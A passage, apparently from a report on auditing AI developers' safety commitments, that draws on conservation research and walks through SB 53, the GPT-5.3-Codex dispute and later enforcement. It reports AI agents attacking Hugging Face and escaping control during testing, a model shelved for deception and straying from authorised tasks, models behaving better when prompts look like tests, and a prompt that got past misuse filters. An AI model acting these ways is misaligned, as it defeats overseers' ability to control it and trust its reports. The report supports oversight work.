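| All squares | 10 of 100 (10%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

The park seems to have saved 23 squares. But that compares mostly remote land with mostly accessible land. To match them, the researchers apply the outside rates to the park's own mix of squares:

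expected loss without the park = 80 × 5% + 20 × 40% = 4 + 8 = 12 squares

The park lost 10 squares, so it saved two. All of its benefit was near the road.

Corrections in real studies can be nearly as large. Graham, Geldmann and colleagues (2021), in *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover*, studied 692 parks from 2000 to 2018. Indonesian parks lost 2.75% of their forest while unprotected land lost 14.6%, an apparent benefit of almost 12 percentage points. Matching the parks with similar unprotected land, which lost only 6.68%, reduced the estimate to about 4 points. In Vietnam, matching raised the estimate from 7.6 to 10.3 points, because the unprotected land most similar to the parks was losing forest faster than average.

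Matching can only correct for factors researchers have measured, such as slope, rainfall and distance to a road. If people stay out of a forest because they fear the landowner next door, satellite images won't show that reason. Papunen and colleagues found that only a minority of studies tested how much their results depended on the assumption that unmeasured factors like this didn't matter.

### Why a good score might not save trees

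Coad and colleagues offer several explanations for the missing link between scores and outcomes. Management may make no difference, though they find it more plausible that good management is necessary but not sufficient. A park with trained rangers and a sound plan can still lose its forest if the government approves a road through it. The samples may also have been too small or the scores too crude. Most of the studies used a single total score for each park, usually from one date, and hunted animals can take years to recover after poaching falls.

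Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because each of the three studies with a counterfactual covered more parks than four of the five positive studies. The outcome each study measured may matter more. All four studies that found no link looked at habitat or fires, while most of the positive ones looked at animals. Patrols can catch poachers, but the spread of farmland also depends on crop prices and land law. Eklund, Coad and colleagues, in *What constitutes a useful measure of protected area effectiveness?*, describe the same split in the wider research.

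Their own study matched 35 parks in Madagascar with similar unprotected forest and found no link between a park's scores and how much deforestation it avoided. But 17 of the parks had lost no forest in five years, and only one had mostly "inadequate" scores, so there was little variation in which to find a link. That one park lost more forest than its matched land, which proves little on its own but is what one would expect if good management were necessary but not sufficient to protect a forest. Bad scores would then predict failure better than good scores predicted success, so a customer would have more reason to worry about Larkmoor's zeros than to be reassured by its threes.

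In Southeast Asia, Graham and colleagues found that parks with higher METT scores avoided more carbon emissions but did not save more forest. They also found that parks with a completed METT assessment did slightly better than parks without one. That may be because assessment helps managers, or only because donors, who often require the assessment, prefer to fund parks that are already doing well.

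*Management effectiveness positively influences forest conservation outcomes in protected areas in Mexico*, by Powlen, Gavin and Jones, did find a link between scores and forest loss after matching. The study divided 46 parks into those with high and low scores and measured forest loss between 2017 and 2019. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its figures.

| Parks | Forest lost | Lost on matched land | Loss prevented | Share of expected loss prevented |
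|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 1.19% | 3.30% | 2.11 points | 64% |
| Low scores | 0.46% | 1.05% | 0.59 points | 56% |

The parks with high scores prevented more than three times as much forest loss as the others. They also lost more than twice as much forest, but they were under much heavier pressure. Comparing forest loss alone would therefore wrongly suggest that higher scores meant worse protection.

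Most of that advantage, though, arises because there was three times as much loss to prevent. As a share of the expected loss, the gap between 64% and 56% is modest. Powlen and colleagues also ran a regression, but the equation they give scores unprotected land as zero, so the result mixes the benefit of a higher score with the benefit of being a park at all. They describe their findings as correlations, and the parks' own staff provided the scores.

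### Staff, money and guards

Geldmann and colleagues tested their four groups of METT questions separately, which avoided the problem of the single total. They had records of 5,956 animal populations in parks and METT assessments of 1,988 parks, but only 217 populations, in 73 parks, appeared in both sets. Two-thirds of the populations were mammals. None of the parks was in North America, Western Europe or Australia, where few parks use METT.

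Only the scores for capacity and resources were associated with better trends in animal numbers. Geldmann and colleagues had expected enforcement to matter too, but their test of it was weak because only one of the five questions in the monitoring and enforcement group is about whether staff can enforce the rules. They warn managers not to use the result to play down enforcement, and say resources are unlikely to achieve their full effect unless some are spent on enforcement.

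The evidence for the link with resources has limits too. The data had no matching populations outside the parks, and the model explained only a small part of the variation in trends. The scores date from 2003 to 2014 but the animal counts date from 1990 to 2012, so in some parks recovering herds may have attracted the money rather than the other way around.

Other studies point the same way, however. In *Capacity shortfalls hinder the performance of marine protected areas globally*, Gill, Mascia and colleagues (2017) analyzed fish data from 218 marine areas. They found that 71% of the areas had helped fish populations, and that staff and budget capacity best predicted how much. Areas with enough staff had ecological effects 2.9 times as large as areas without.

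On land, Bruner, Gullison and colleagues (2001), in *Effectiveness of Parks in Protecting Tropical Biodiversity*, had already found that guards mattered. According to CIFOR's *Guess what?*, they studied 93 parks in 22 countries, all under pressure from people, so the emptiest parks were excluded. Scientific American's *Protecting Tropical Biodiversity* reports that a park's success correlated most strongly with the density of its guards. The median density in the 15 most effective parks was more than eight times that in the 15 least effective. The study relied on questionnaires, and comparing the two ends of a ranking can make the difference look large, but outsiders can at least count guards.

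The way METT counts guards also helps explain the odd result on enforcement. It includes them in staff numbers, so a park that hires 20 more guards raises its score for resources, even if all 20 work only on enforcement.

Some evidence suggests that it matters who runs a park. *Shared governance increases marine protected area effectiveness* reports more fish by weight where governments shared authority with other groups than where state agencies managed alone. The estimated effect was 0.32, give or take 0.31, so the range only just excludes zero. Desbureaux and colleagues compared African parks run in partnership with outside organisations to similar parks without a partner. Tree loss was 55% lower in the partnership parks, according to a summary by Vote Earth Now. This is a more direct test than a score, because it is based on an actual change in management. But partners can choose where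 they work and may avoid the most difficult parks.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalents of guards and budgets are the number of testers, the computing power they get and the time they have before a launch. The parks research is a reason to ask for figures on these early. It can't show that a developer with more testers will have fewer accidents, because nobody has yet compared tester numbers with accident rates.

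### Fishing boats seen by radar

Two studies published in *Science* in July 2025 checked marine parks without relying on the people who run them. Many ships broadcast their position, but captains can switch the signal off, and some boats don't have to carry the equipment. Radar satellites detect vessels whether or not they broadcast, and AI software then identifies the fishing boats.

*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found industrial fishing vessels in 47% of coastal marine parks. About 67% of the detections matched no public tracking signal. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in parks that ban industrial fishing, one-ninth the density in unprotected national waters.

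Much of the contrast comes from differences in the samples. The figures below come from the two papers, as well as from Beckwith's *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas* and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*.

| | Seguin and colleagues | Raynor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
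| Parks | 6,021 coastal parks of all kinds | 1,380 parks that ban industrial fishing |
| Parks in the main radar analysis | 6,021 | 455 |
| Years | 2022–2024 | 2017–2021 |
| Main measure | Share of parks with any vessel | Vessels per square kilometre |

Seguin and Mouillot give the sample size as "more than 3,000" parks in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, an article for general readers. But the University of Montpellier's press release of the same title gives 6,000, which agrees with Beckwith, so 6,021 is probably right. They also write that industrial fishing in parks is at least a third greater than earlier estimates, but the paper gives 28%.

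The two studies also covered parks with different fishing rules. Seguin and colleagues grouped parks by IUCN category, which is a poor guide to whether boats may fish there, so many of the vessels they detected weren't breaking any rules. Raynor and colleagues included only parks where the law bans industrial fishing. In GIJN's *Using AI and Satellites to Track Illegal Fishing in Marine Protected Areas*, Raynor writes that the broader sample had about eight times as many detections as the parks with bans. Seguin and Mouillot agree that they saw fewer vessels in the few parks that prohibit all extraction.

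The choice of measure can change which parks look better. Of the 455 strictly protected parks in Raynor and colleagues' main radar analysis, 75% had a fishing vessel in at least one image. By the measure behind the 47% headline, they would look worse than parks in general. They looked clean because boats were rare, but a large park that satellites image often will eventually show one. When the researchers added parks with fewer images, for a total of 638, the share with no vessel rose from 25% to 42%.

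Anyone counting incidents at AI companies faces the same choice between recording how often serious misuse happens and recording whether it has ever happened. The frequency is more informative, because a company with a hundred million users will almost certainly have had at least one serious case.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* found that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing worldwide did not appear in public tracking systems, and Seguin and Mouillot report similar untracked shares inside and outside parks. The 67% therefore doesn't show that boats switch off their signals to sneak into parks. In parks in the most restrictive category, however, the untracked share was 80%, which may be a sign of some deliberate hiding.

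In Raynor and colleagues' study, tracking signals missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar found, which shows the danger of relying on signals that the observed party controls. But radar can't detect boats shorter than 15 metres, misses many between 15 and 30 metres, and does not cover most of the high seas. It also records only where a vessel was when the satellite passed, not whether its nets were down. To check whether detections indicate fishing, Seguin and colleagues compared them with known hours of fishing and found that the two were closely related.

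### Promises that cost nothing to keep

A park may have no boats in it even if its fishing ban had no effect. Raynor acknowledges in the GIJN article that her team could not tell whether the bans worked because of enforcement or because governments had placed them where there was little fishing anyway. Seguin and colleagues found that a park's size and remoteness explained the presence of vessels better than its management category did.

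Seguin and Mouillot give the example of France, which announced in June 2025 that it would strictly protect 4% of the waters around its mainland and ban bottom trawling there. Nearly all of that area is deep water where bottom trawling was already illegal, so France can expect high compliance even though the new ban changes little.

An AI developer can also score well by making promises that are easy to keep. Larkmoor could promise that its coding assistant will never operate a nuclear reactor. No customer has asked for this, so Larkmoor would always keep the promise and do well on a scorecard that counted kept promises. The auditor should therefore ask what the company has given up to keep each promise, such as a sale refused, a launch delayed or a feature dropped. A promise that has required no such sacrifice still has some value, because circumstances may change, but its clean record doesn't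 show how the company would behave if keeping it meant giving something up.

At sea, researchers can partly avoid the problem by comparing fishing just inside and just outside a park's boundary. The water on both sides is about equally remote and rich in fish, so a sudden drop in fishing at the line is probably due to the rules. Montero-Mestre and Maldonado (2025), in *Illuminating the Shadows*, used this kind of method, called regression discontinuity, and found that marine parks significantly reduce industrial fishing within their boundaries. The method can overstate the benefit if boats that leave the park fish along its edge instead.

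An AI auditor can do better by switching the protection off. Suppose testers try to get Larkmoor's assistant to help them break into a computer network, making 200 attempts with the misuse filter on and 200 with it off. They then run the same test on a weaker assistant from Pellbrook, an invented rival.

| | Successes with the filter off | Successes with the filter on | Prevented by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
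| Larkmoor | 60 of 200 | 6 of 200 | 54 |
| Pellbrook | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 0 |

Larkmoor's filter stopped 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while Pellbrook's stopped none. Pellbrook's assistant is safe for now because it isn't good at hacking, and it will stop being safe if Pellbrook's next model is good at hacking. An outsider who could test only the public products would see attacks succeed 3% of the time against Larkmoor and 2% against Pellbrook, and might prefer Pellbrook. Those rates should still matter to a customer choosing a product today, but an auditor judging a safeguard needs the last column.

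This works for filters but not for most other promises, because nobody can rerun last year with, say, a different board of directors. Coad and colleagues describe a similar problem with Indian tigers, which in many areas live only in parks, leaving no unprotected tigers for comparison. They suggest that managers should at least say what they think would have happened without each measure. One Australian scorecard already includes a question about whether a change was due to the managers' own work or to outside causes. Larkmoor's safety team could write down its expectations before each launch, when it can't yet adjust them to fit the result.

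### What could do the job of radar

Radar is useful because neither the park's managers nor the ships' captains control it. No single source of evidence about AI developers is as independent or covers as much, but several cover some of what developers do.

Incident reports record harm that has happened, and some come from the victims. If an AI model breaks into a company's systems, the company may notice even if the model's developer doesn't. But many incidents leave no victim who can tell what happened. Someone who gets help with a dangerous experiment has no reason to report it, and a person who loses money to a fraudulent email may never know that a model wrote it.

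The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look. If Anthropic had never searched its old logs for break-ins during hacking tests, it would have reported fewer incidents. The number may therefore rise when a company improves its monitoring, just as a park's recorded poaching may rise when it hires more rangers. A fair comparison would also divide the number of incidents by the amount of use, since two incidents among one million users is a higher rate than five among ten million.

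Anyone with an account can test a released model by attacking it and counting how often its safeguards fail. This is the closest equivalent to detecting fishing boats by radar, because the tester doesn't need the developer's help, although the developer may block the account. If several groups run the same attacks every month, they can see whether a safeguard has weakened since launch.

Such tests cover only what the public can reach. They would not have revealed that the platforms of Anthropic's contractors lacked filters, and they can't show who has copied the model weights or what staff do with an unreleased model. A model may also behave better than usual when a prompt looks like a test.

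**Whistleblowers** can report what outsiders can't see. But the people who revealed the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power spoke only after OpenAI had closed the team, when it was too late to help. Employees' accounts may also be incomplete or influenced by a grievance, so they need checking against records. Silence is weak evidence of good conduct, particularly if departing employees risk losing money by speaking.

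**Release dates and report dates.** If a developer promises to publish its test results by the day of release, anyone can compare the two dates. The comparison takes little effort and is hard to dispute. Anyone could see that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. But the public dates can make a developer look more or less compliant than it was, as three invented releases by Larkmoor show. Larkmoor's release gate requires it to finish tests before more than 50 staff use a model, and to publish a report by release day.

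| Model | Tests finish | More than 50 staff use it | Public release | Report published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 February | 10 February | 3 March | 3 March |
| B | 9 June | 1 May | 12 June | 12 June |
| C | 18 August | 20 August | 1 September | 15 September |

B is the serious failure, because staff used an untested model for more than five weeks. With C, Larkmoor did the tests on time but published them two weeks late. An outsider sees only the last two columns, in which A and B look perfect and C is late. The late report is still a broken promise, and a good reason to ask for the other dates.

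The gaps in these sources are different, so it helps to combine them. Comparing two sources can even give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose that a developer's own logs reveal 40 incidents in a year and outsiders report 25, and that ten incidents are on both lists. Outsiders found ten of the company's 40, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, then:

total incidents ≈ 25 ÷ (10 ÷ 40) = 100

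Together, the two lists contain 55 different incidents, so about 45 of the estimated 100 would be on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal numbers from repeated trapping. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But the most conspicuous incidents probably appear on both, so the true total is probably higher than 100.

### Comparing AI scores with results

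Researchers could use results from sources like these to begin testing the scorecards themselves, but they would have very few companies to compare. With nine companies, the correlation between scores and results would have to be at least 0.67 (where 1 is a perfect match) to meet the usual standard for ruling out chance, compared with 0.23 for 73 parks. They could easily miss a real but moderate link between scores and safety.

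Comparing releases would give researchers more cases. Nine companies with six releases each would provide 54, and researchers could check whether the safeguards on models that scored higher before launch failed less often afterwards. Releases from the same company have much in common, so researchers would learn less from 54 releases than from 54 separate companies. Matching would matter here too, because a model that can find flaws in software attracts more attackers than one that can't. If researchers didn't allow for this, they might find that companies with the best safeguards had the most incidents, as with the high-scoring parks in Mexico.

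Auditors should fix and date their scores before anyone knows the results. An auditor who has just read about a break-in at a company will probably mark its security down, and the low score will then appear to have predicted the break-in.

### What a quiet year shows

Companies and their critics both care most about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic. Because these events are rare, a year without one is very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

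Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year if a safeguard is useless and 0.1% if it works. An auditor who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely sees a year go by without one. The probability that the safeguard works is now:

0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.99) ≈ 50.2%

The quiet year raised the auditor's estimate by about a fifth of a percentage point. Ten quiet years would raise it only to about 52%, because even a useless safeguard would have a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident. It would take about 3,000 quiet years to show, from that evidence alone and with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 0.1% a year. Ten companies would need three centuries to accumulate that many, and their models would have to stay the same throughout.

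More common events are far more useful. Suppose a good filter lets through 2% of skilled attacks and a poor one lets through 20%. Testers could make 30 attempts in a week. All 30 would fail about 55% of the time with the good filter and 0.1% of the time with the poor one. An auditor who began with even odds and saw all 30 fail would then be more than 99% sure that the filter was good.

The 30 attempts show only that the filter stops attacks like those the testers tried. Someone planning an epidemic might be more patient than the testers, or might have stolen the model weights, which would make the filter irrelevant. The auditor can narrow the gap between the tests and real attacks by hiring better testers and studying near misses, such as a theft that failed only because the thief's connection dropped.

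## What should follow from a bad score

Larkmoor's auditor now has a list of failures and some idea of which ones matter. If nobody has to act on them, next year's audit will probably find them again. Conservationists have seen this happen worldwide, because for years the main record of park assessments left out the results.

### Counting assessments

In 2010 the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity set a goal of assessing the management of 60% of the world's protected area by 2015. A global database tracked the assessments, but until 2025 it recorded only where they had taken place, not their results (Klimmek, Bingham and colleagues, 2026, in *Protected and Conserved Area Effectiveness*), so a park that scored 20% counted as much as one that scored 90%.

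By January 2026 the database held 33,206 records, made with 77 methods and covering 21,902 sites, or 6.7% of the total. The 2015 goal was set by area, so the share of sites doesn't show how far countries fell short. Klimmek and colleagues also give 5.23% on land and 1.92% at sea, but their wording could mean a share of protected area or a share of all land and sea. Even on the second, more generous reading, countries have assessed only about 30% of protected land, since about 17.6% of the world's land is protected.

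The database now has 12 questions about results, such as whether a park has enough staff and whether its wildlife has at least held steady since the last assessment. Answering them and sending evidence are both optional. Similarly, under the current global target, governments are asked to report how much land and sea they protect, but they can choose whether to report how much of it is effectively managed.

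Klimmek and colleagues write that some people have hesitated to share results because a bad result might cost them funding. Some managers are tempted to inflate their scores for the same reason. Any plan for responding to bad scores therefore has to avoid making people hide them.

A government that counted published AI safety frameworks would repeat the database's mistake. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to have frameworks by a certain date. It is easy to check whether they did, but a company could meet the deadline with a vague framework.

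### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by making a company's own framework legally binding. The table summarises the main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Most apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

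| Subject | Duty | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including danger thresholds and the security of model weights. | How strict it must be |
| Changes | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. | Notice before the change |
| New models | By release day, publish a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. | Any duty to involve outsiders |
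| Use inside the company | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months. | Publication |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. | Many incidents that injure nobody |
| Whistleblowers | Let safety staff report serious dangers and violations without retaliation, and give them an anonymous channel. | Most other staff, who rely on older laws |

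The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Stealing model weights or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a thief copied Larkmoor's best model, the theft alone would not trigger a report. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

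SB 53 does not require anyone in the state government to approve a company's framework or routinely check that the company follows it. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. In summer 2025, the bill included a section on independent audits (Stanford Law School, 2025). Legislators removed the audits, which would have started in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns (California Legislature, 2025, committee analysis). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to another analysis by the California Legislature.

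Without audits, the attorney general depends on incident reports, whistleblowers and outsiders who read the companies' documents closely. The first prominent accusation under the law came from an outside group in February 2026.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex is an OpenAI model for writing software. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), the company announced that this was the first model it would treat as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model was that dangerous, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

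OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table of what each rating requires. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs protection against misuse before public release and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment".

The disagreement is about a different column, which describes the risk. According to that column, a model with these hacking skills could get around OpenAI's own monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

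The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken both its own framework and SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were needed only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. It said its tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

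The text favours the Midas Project, because the safeguards column uses the word "require" and sets no condition about autonomy. OpenAI has an argument too, since the column's heading calls its contents "guidelines" and the risk column suggests why the safeguards are there. In April 2025, before the dispute, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. That supports OpenAI's claim that the wording is ambiguous, but it also means the company had nearly ten months to fix it.

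OpenAI had weak evidence about the model's autonomy. In the system card, it wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model early, saw it still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that the model could run an attack on its own, though it doesn't prove it. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule out the danger. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been required on either reading.

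There is much less doubt about whether the safeguards were in place. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be enough for the formal safeguards report its framework describes.

The misuse safeguards, which the Midas Project's complaint did not cover, raise a different problem. OpenAI had put them in place, but the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a prompt that got past them. With up to 200 tries, the prompt worked on about 78% of the forbidden requests in one set. OpenAI's own testers found six such universal methods, but the company decided they were no reason to delay the release. Its framework allows this because safeguards must reduce risk "sufficiently" and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient. Larkmoor's testable promise, that outside testers will find no reliable way past the filter,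 would probably have blocked the release.

### How an audit could have settled it

Most of this dispute was avoidable. The table shows what an auditor could have done and when.

| Step | When | What it would have established |
|---|---|---|
| Split the framework into testable clauses | April 2025 | The safeguards column sets no condition about autonomy, so the auditor asks OpenAI in writing whether one applies. |
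| Rate the "if" and the "then" separately | Before any model is rated High | OpenAI has working tests for hacking, but its misalignment safeguards are not ready. |
| Check use inside the company | Before release | How many staff are using the model, and whether that counts as "large-scale" |
| Read the release records | At release | Whether the Safety Advisory Group discussed the clause, and what it decided |
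| Compare dated copies | After release | The framework had not changed, and OpenAI gave its narrower reading in the system card. |

Asking the written question in April 2025 would have been the easiest step and probably the most useful. The answer would not have delayed any OpenAI model at that point, so the company had little reason to prefer the convenient reading. If it had said that the safeguards depended on autonomy, the auditor could have recorded a weaker promise. If it had said that they did not, the February release would have been a clear breach.

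The release records would show whether OpenAI had settled on its interpretation in advance. The system card already links the internal risk to long-range autonomy, so the company didn't invent the connection after the complaint. But a memo from January explaining why the clause did not apply would be much better evidence of good faith than a paragraph published with the model.

An audit could not have shown whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, because nobody had a reliable test. It also could not have decided the legal question. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would have to decide how to treat a company that followed a reasonable but mistaken reading of its own rules.

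### What the attorney general has done since

Nolan reports that in February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office appears not to have announced a decision on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint since. Its public action against OpenAI has concerned the attack on Hugging Face in July.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of that attack in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. The office sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly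 two and a half days. The filing also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack and says it has since tightened its test environments and added monitoring.

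The suit relies on two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances, probably in part because they let a court order OpenAI to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. The attack also seems to have injured nobody, so it might not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53.

The fines in the suit could be small. The unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be:

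80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

A court could reach a much higher figure by counting every misled customer instead. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the public than the fine.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A critic told Fortune (2026) that this would burden smaller developers and protect established ones. The objection is reasonable, but legislators could address it by applying the new requirement only to developers above the existing $500 million threshold.

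The state also needs people who can check what companies tell it. Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. A regulator without such staff would have much the same problem as a park with good laws but no rangers to enforce them.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

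OpenAI's release process has also stopped a model's release. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was too deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

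OpenAI gave up a planned launch while its competitors were still releasing models, so somebody inside the company was able to say no and the executives accepted it. This is better evidence of enforcement than a year of releases in which every model passed. A refused release also counts towards rating the gate as "actively enforced".

An outsider still can't tell whether a written rule stopped the release or the executives used their discretion. A model that deceives its users and strays from its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. California was also investigating the company over agents that had escaped its control, so releasing another hard-to-control model that month would have been unusually risky. Without that investigation, the same test results might have led to a different decision.

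It is also unclear from the public reports whether staff kept using the model inside the company. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the successor passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, at the same pass mark, the gate worked. If OpenAI had changed the tests in between, the delay would be much weaker evidence of enforcement. An auditor could check by asking for both models' results and the date the company set the pass mark.

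OpenAI seems to have improved the monitoring that was inadequate in February. It says it now monitors all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and that the monitors can prompt a security team to interrupt risky activity. The auditor should test this by staging a harmless violation and timing the security team's response.

### What other regulators can do

The US Federal Trade Commission has no special law on AI safety, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers, so a published safety commitment can become evidence against the company.

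By early October 2026 the FTC seemed likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Later that month, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios then reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that a company has broken the law.

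The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they have promised to. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and appears not to have fined anyone under them yet. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | What it can punish | Maximum fine | Other powers |
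|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Breaking a published framework, failing to publish or report, making false statements | $1 million per violation | None against the developer's safety practices |
| California's unfair competition law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation | Court orders and repayment |
| US law on deceptive practices (FTC) | Misleading or unfair conduct | Usually none for a first offence | Orders, with fines for breaking them |
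| EU AI Act | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Testing models, and restricting or recalling them |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Failing to publish or follow safety plans or report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | – |

The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The EU can also test a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of what the safeguards do.

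Laws that punish only broken promises give companies a reason to make vague promises. Under SB 53, Larkmoor would run less legal risk by promising "appropriate safeguards" than by promising ten days of outside testing. The law limits this a little by listing the topics that a framework must cover.

### When a fine is cheaper than a delay

Suppose that SB 53 applies to Larkmoor, which expects its new model to earn $2 million a week. Finishing the promised tests would take three more weeks and cost it $6 million in sales. If it skips the tests, there is a 10% chance that anyone will find out, and a court would then impose the maximum fine for one violation:

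expected fine = 10% × $1 million = $100,000

Skipping the tests is far cheaper for Larkmoor than waiting, and would be even if it were certain to be caught. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $60 million to make waiting cheaper. Lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity add to the cost of breaking a promise, and a court might find more than one violation. But fines this small can't deter companies on their own.

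An order to withhold the model until the tests are finished works better, because it takes away what Larkmoor would gain by skipping them. It also has little effect on an honest company, which would have waited anyway. The order has to come before the release or soon after it, which is a good reason for an auditor to monitor releases as they happen as well as review the file a year later.

The same arithmetic applies when a company finds its own mistake. If hiding it carries an expected fine of $100,000, a company that cares only about money will report it only if reporting costs less than that. Regulators can encourage reporting by being more lenient with companies that come forward, or by raising the chance of catching those that don't. Audits raise that chance. They also make leniency harder to abuse, because somebody can check that the company has reported everything.

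A park often scores badly because it can't afford rangers, so cutting its budget would make the problem worse. A large developer that scores badly can usually afford more testers but has chosen to spend the money elsewhere. Fining the developer is therefore less likely to damage its safety work than cutting a park's budget is to damage conservation, though ordering it to hire testers would address the problem more directly.

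### From correction to penalty

The response should depend on what went wrong, not on the total score. Larkmoor's 70% reflects both a vacant post, which is a routine staffing problem, and three customers with an unfiltered model, which is an emergency. The table gives a response to each kind of failure, starting with the mildest. Larkmoor has not done what the last two examples describe.

| Failure | Example at Larkmoor | Response | Who can act |
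|---|---|---|---|
| The promise is too vague to test | A tenth of computing power for safety research | Define the promise or withdraw it publicly within 30 days. | The auditor, by publishing the gap |
| Records are missing | Nobody noted which version the team tested. | Record a hash of every version, and repeat the main tests on the one now on sale. | The safety chief and the board |
| An essential control fails | Three customers have a version with no misuse filter. | Turn on the filter that day, search those customers' logs for misuse, and hold the next release until the control passes a new test. | The board, and large customers through their contracts |
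| The same control fails again | Sales staff give a fourth customer the unfiltered version. | Pay for an outside monitor who must approve all special access. | The board, a regulator or a court |
| The company hides a failure | Larkmoor tells customers that every version has the filter. | Correct the statement publicly, and face an investigation and a penalty. | The attorney general or the FTC |

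Some failures warrant skipping the early steps. If the search of the three customers' logs showed that one customer had used the assistant to break into a hospital, Larkmoor should tell the hospital and the authorities at once. A company should also face a stronger response for concealing a small fault than for reporting a larger one, because concealment makes all its other answers less reliable.

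People without legal powers can act on most of this list. A bank that buys Larkmoor's assistant could put the release gate in its contract, with the right to stop paying if the gate fails. It could also ask for the auditor's findings before each renewal. Customers have an advantage over regulators because they don't have to prove that anyone broke a law. They are less useful against harms to other people, since a bank loses nothing when a model helps someone attack a hospital.

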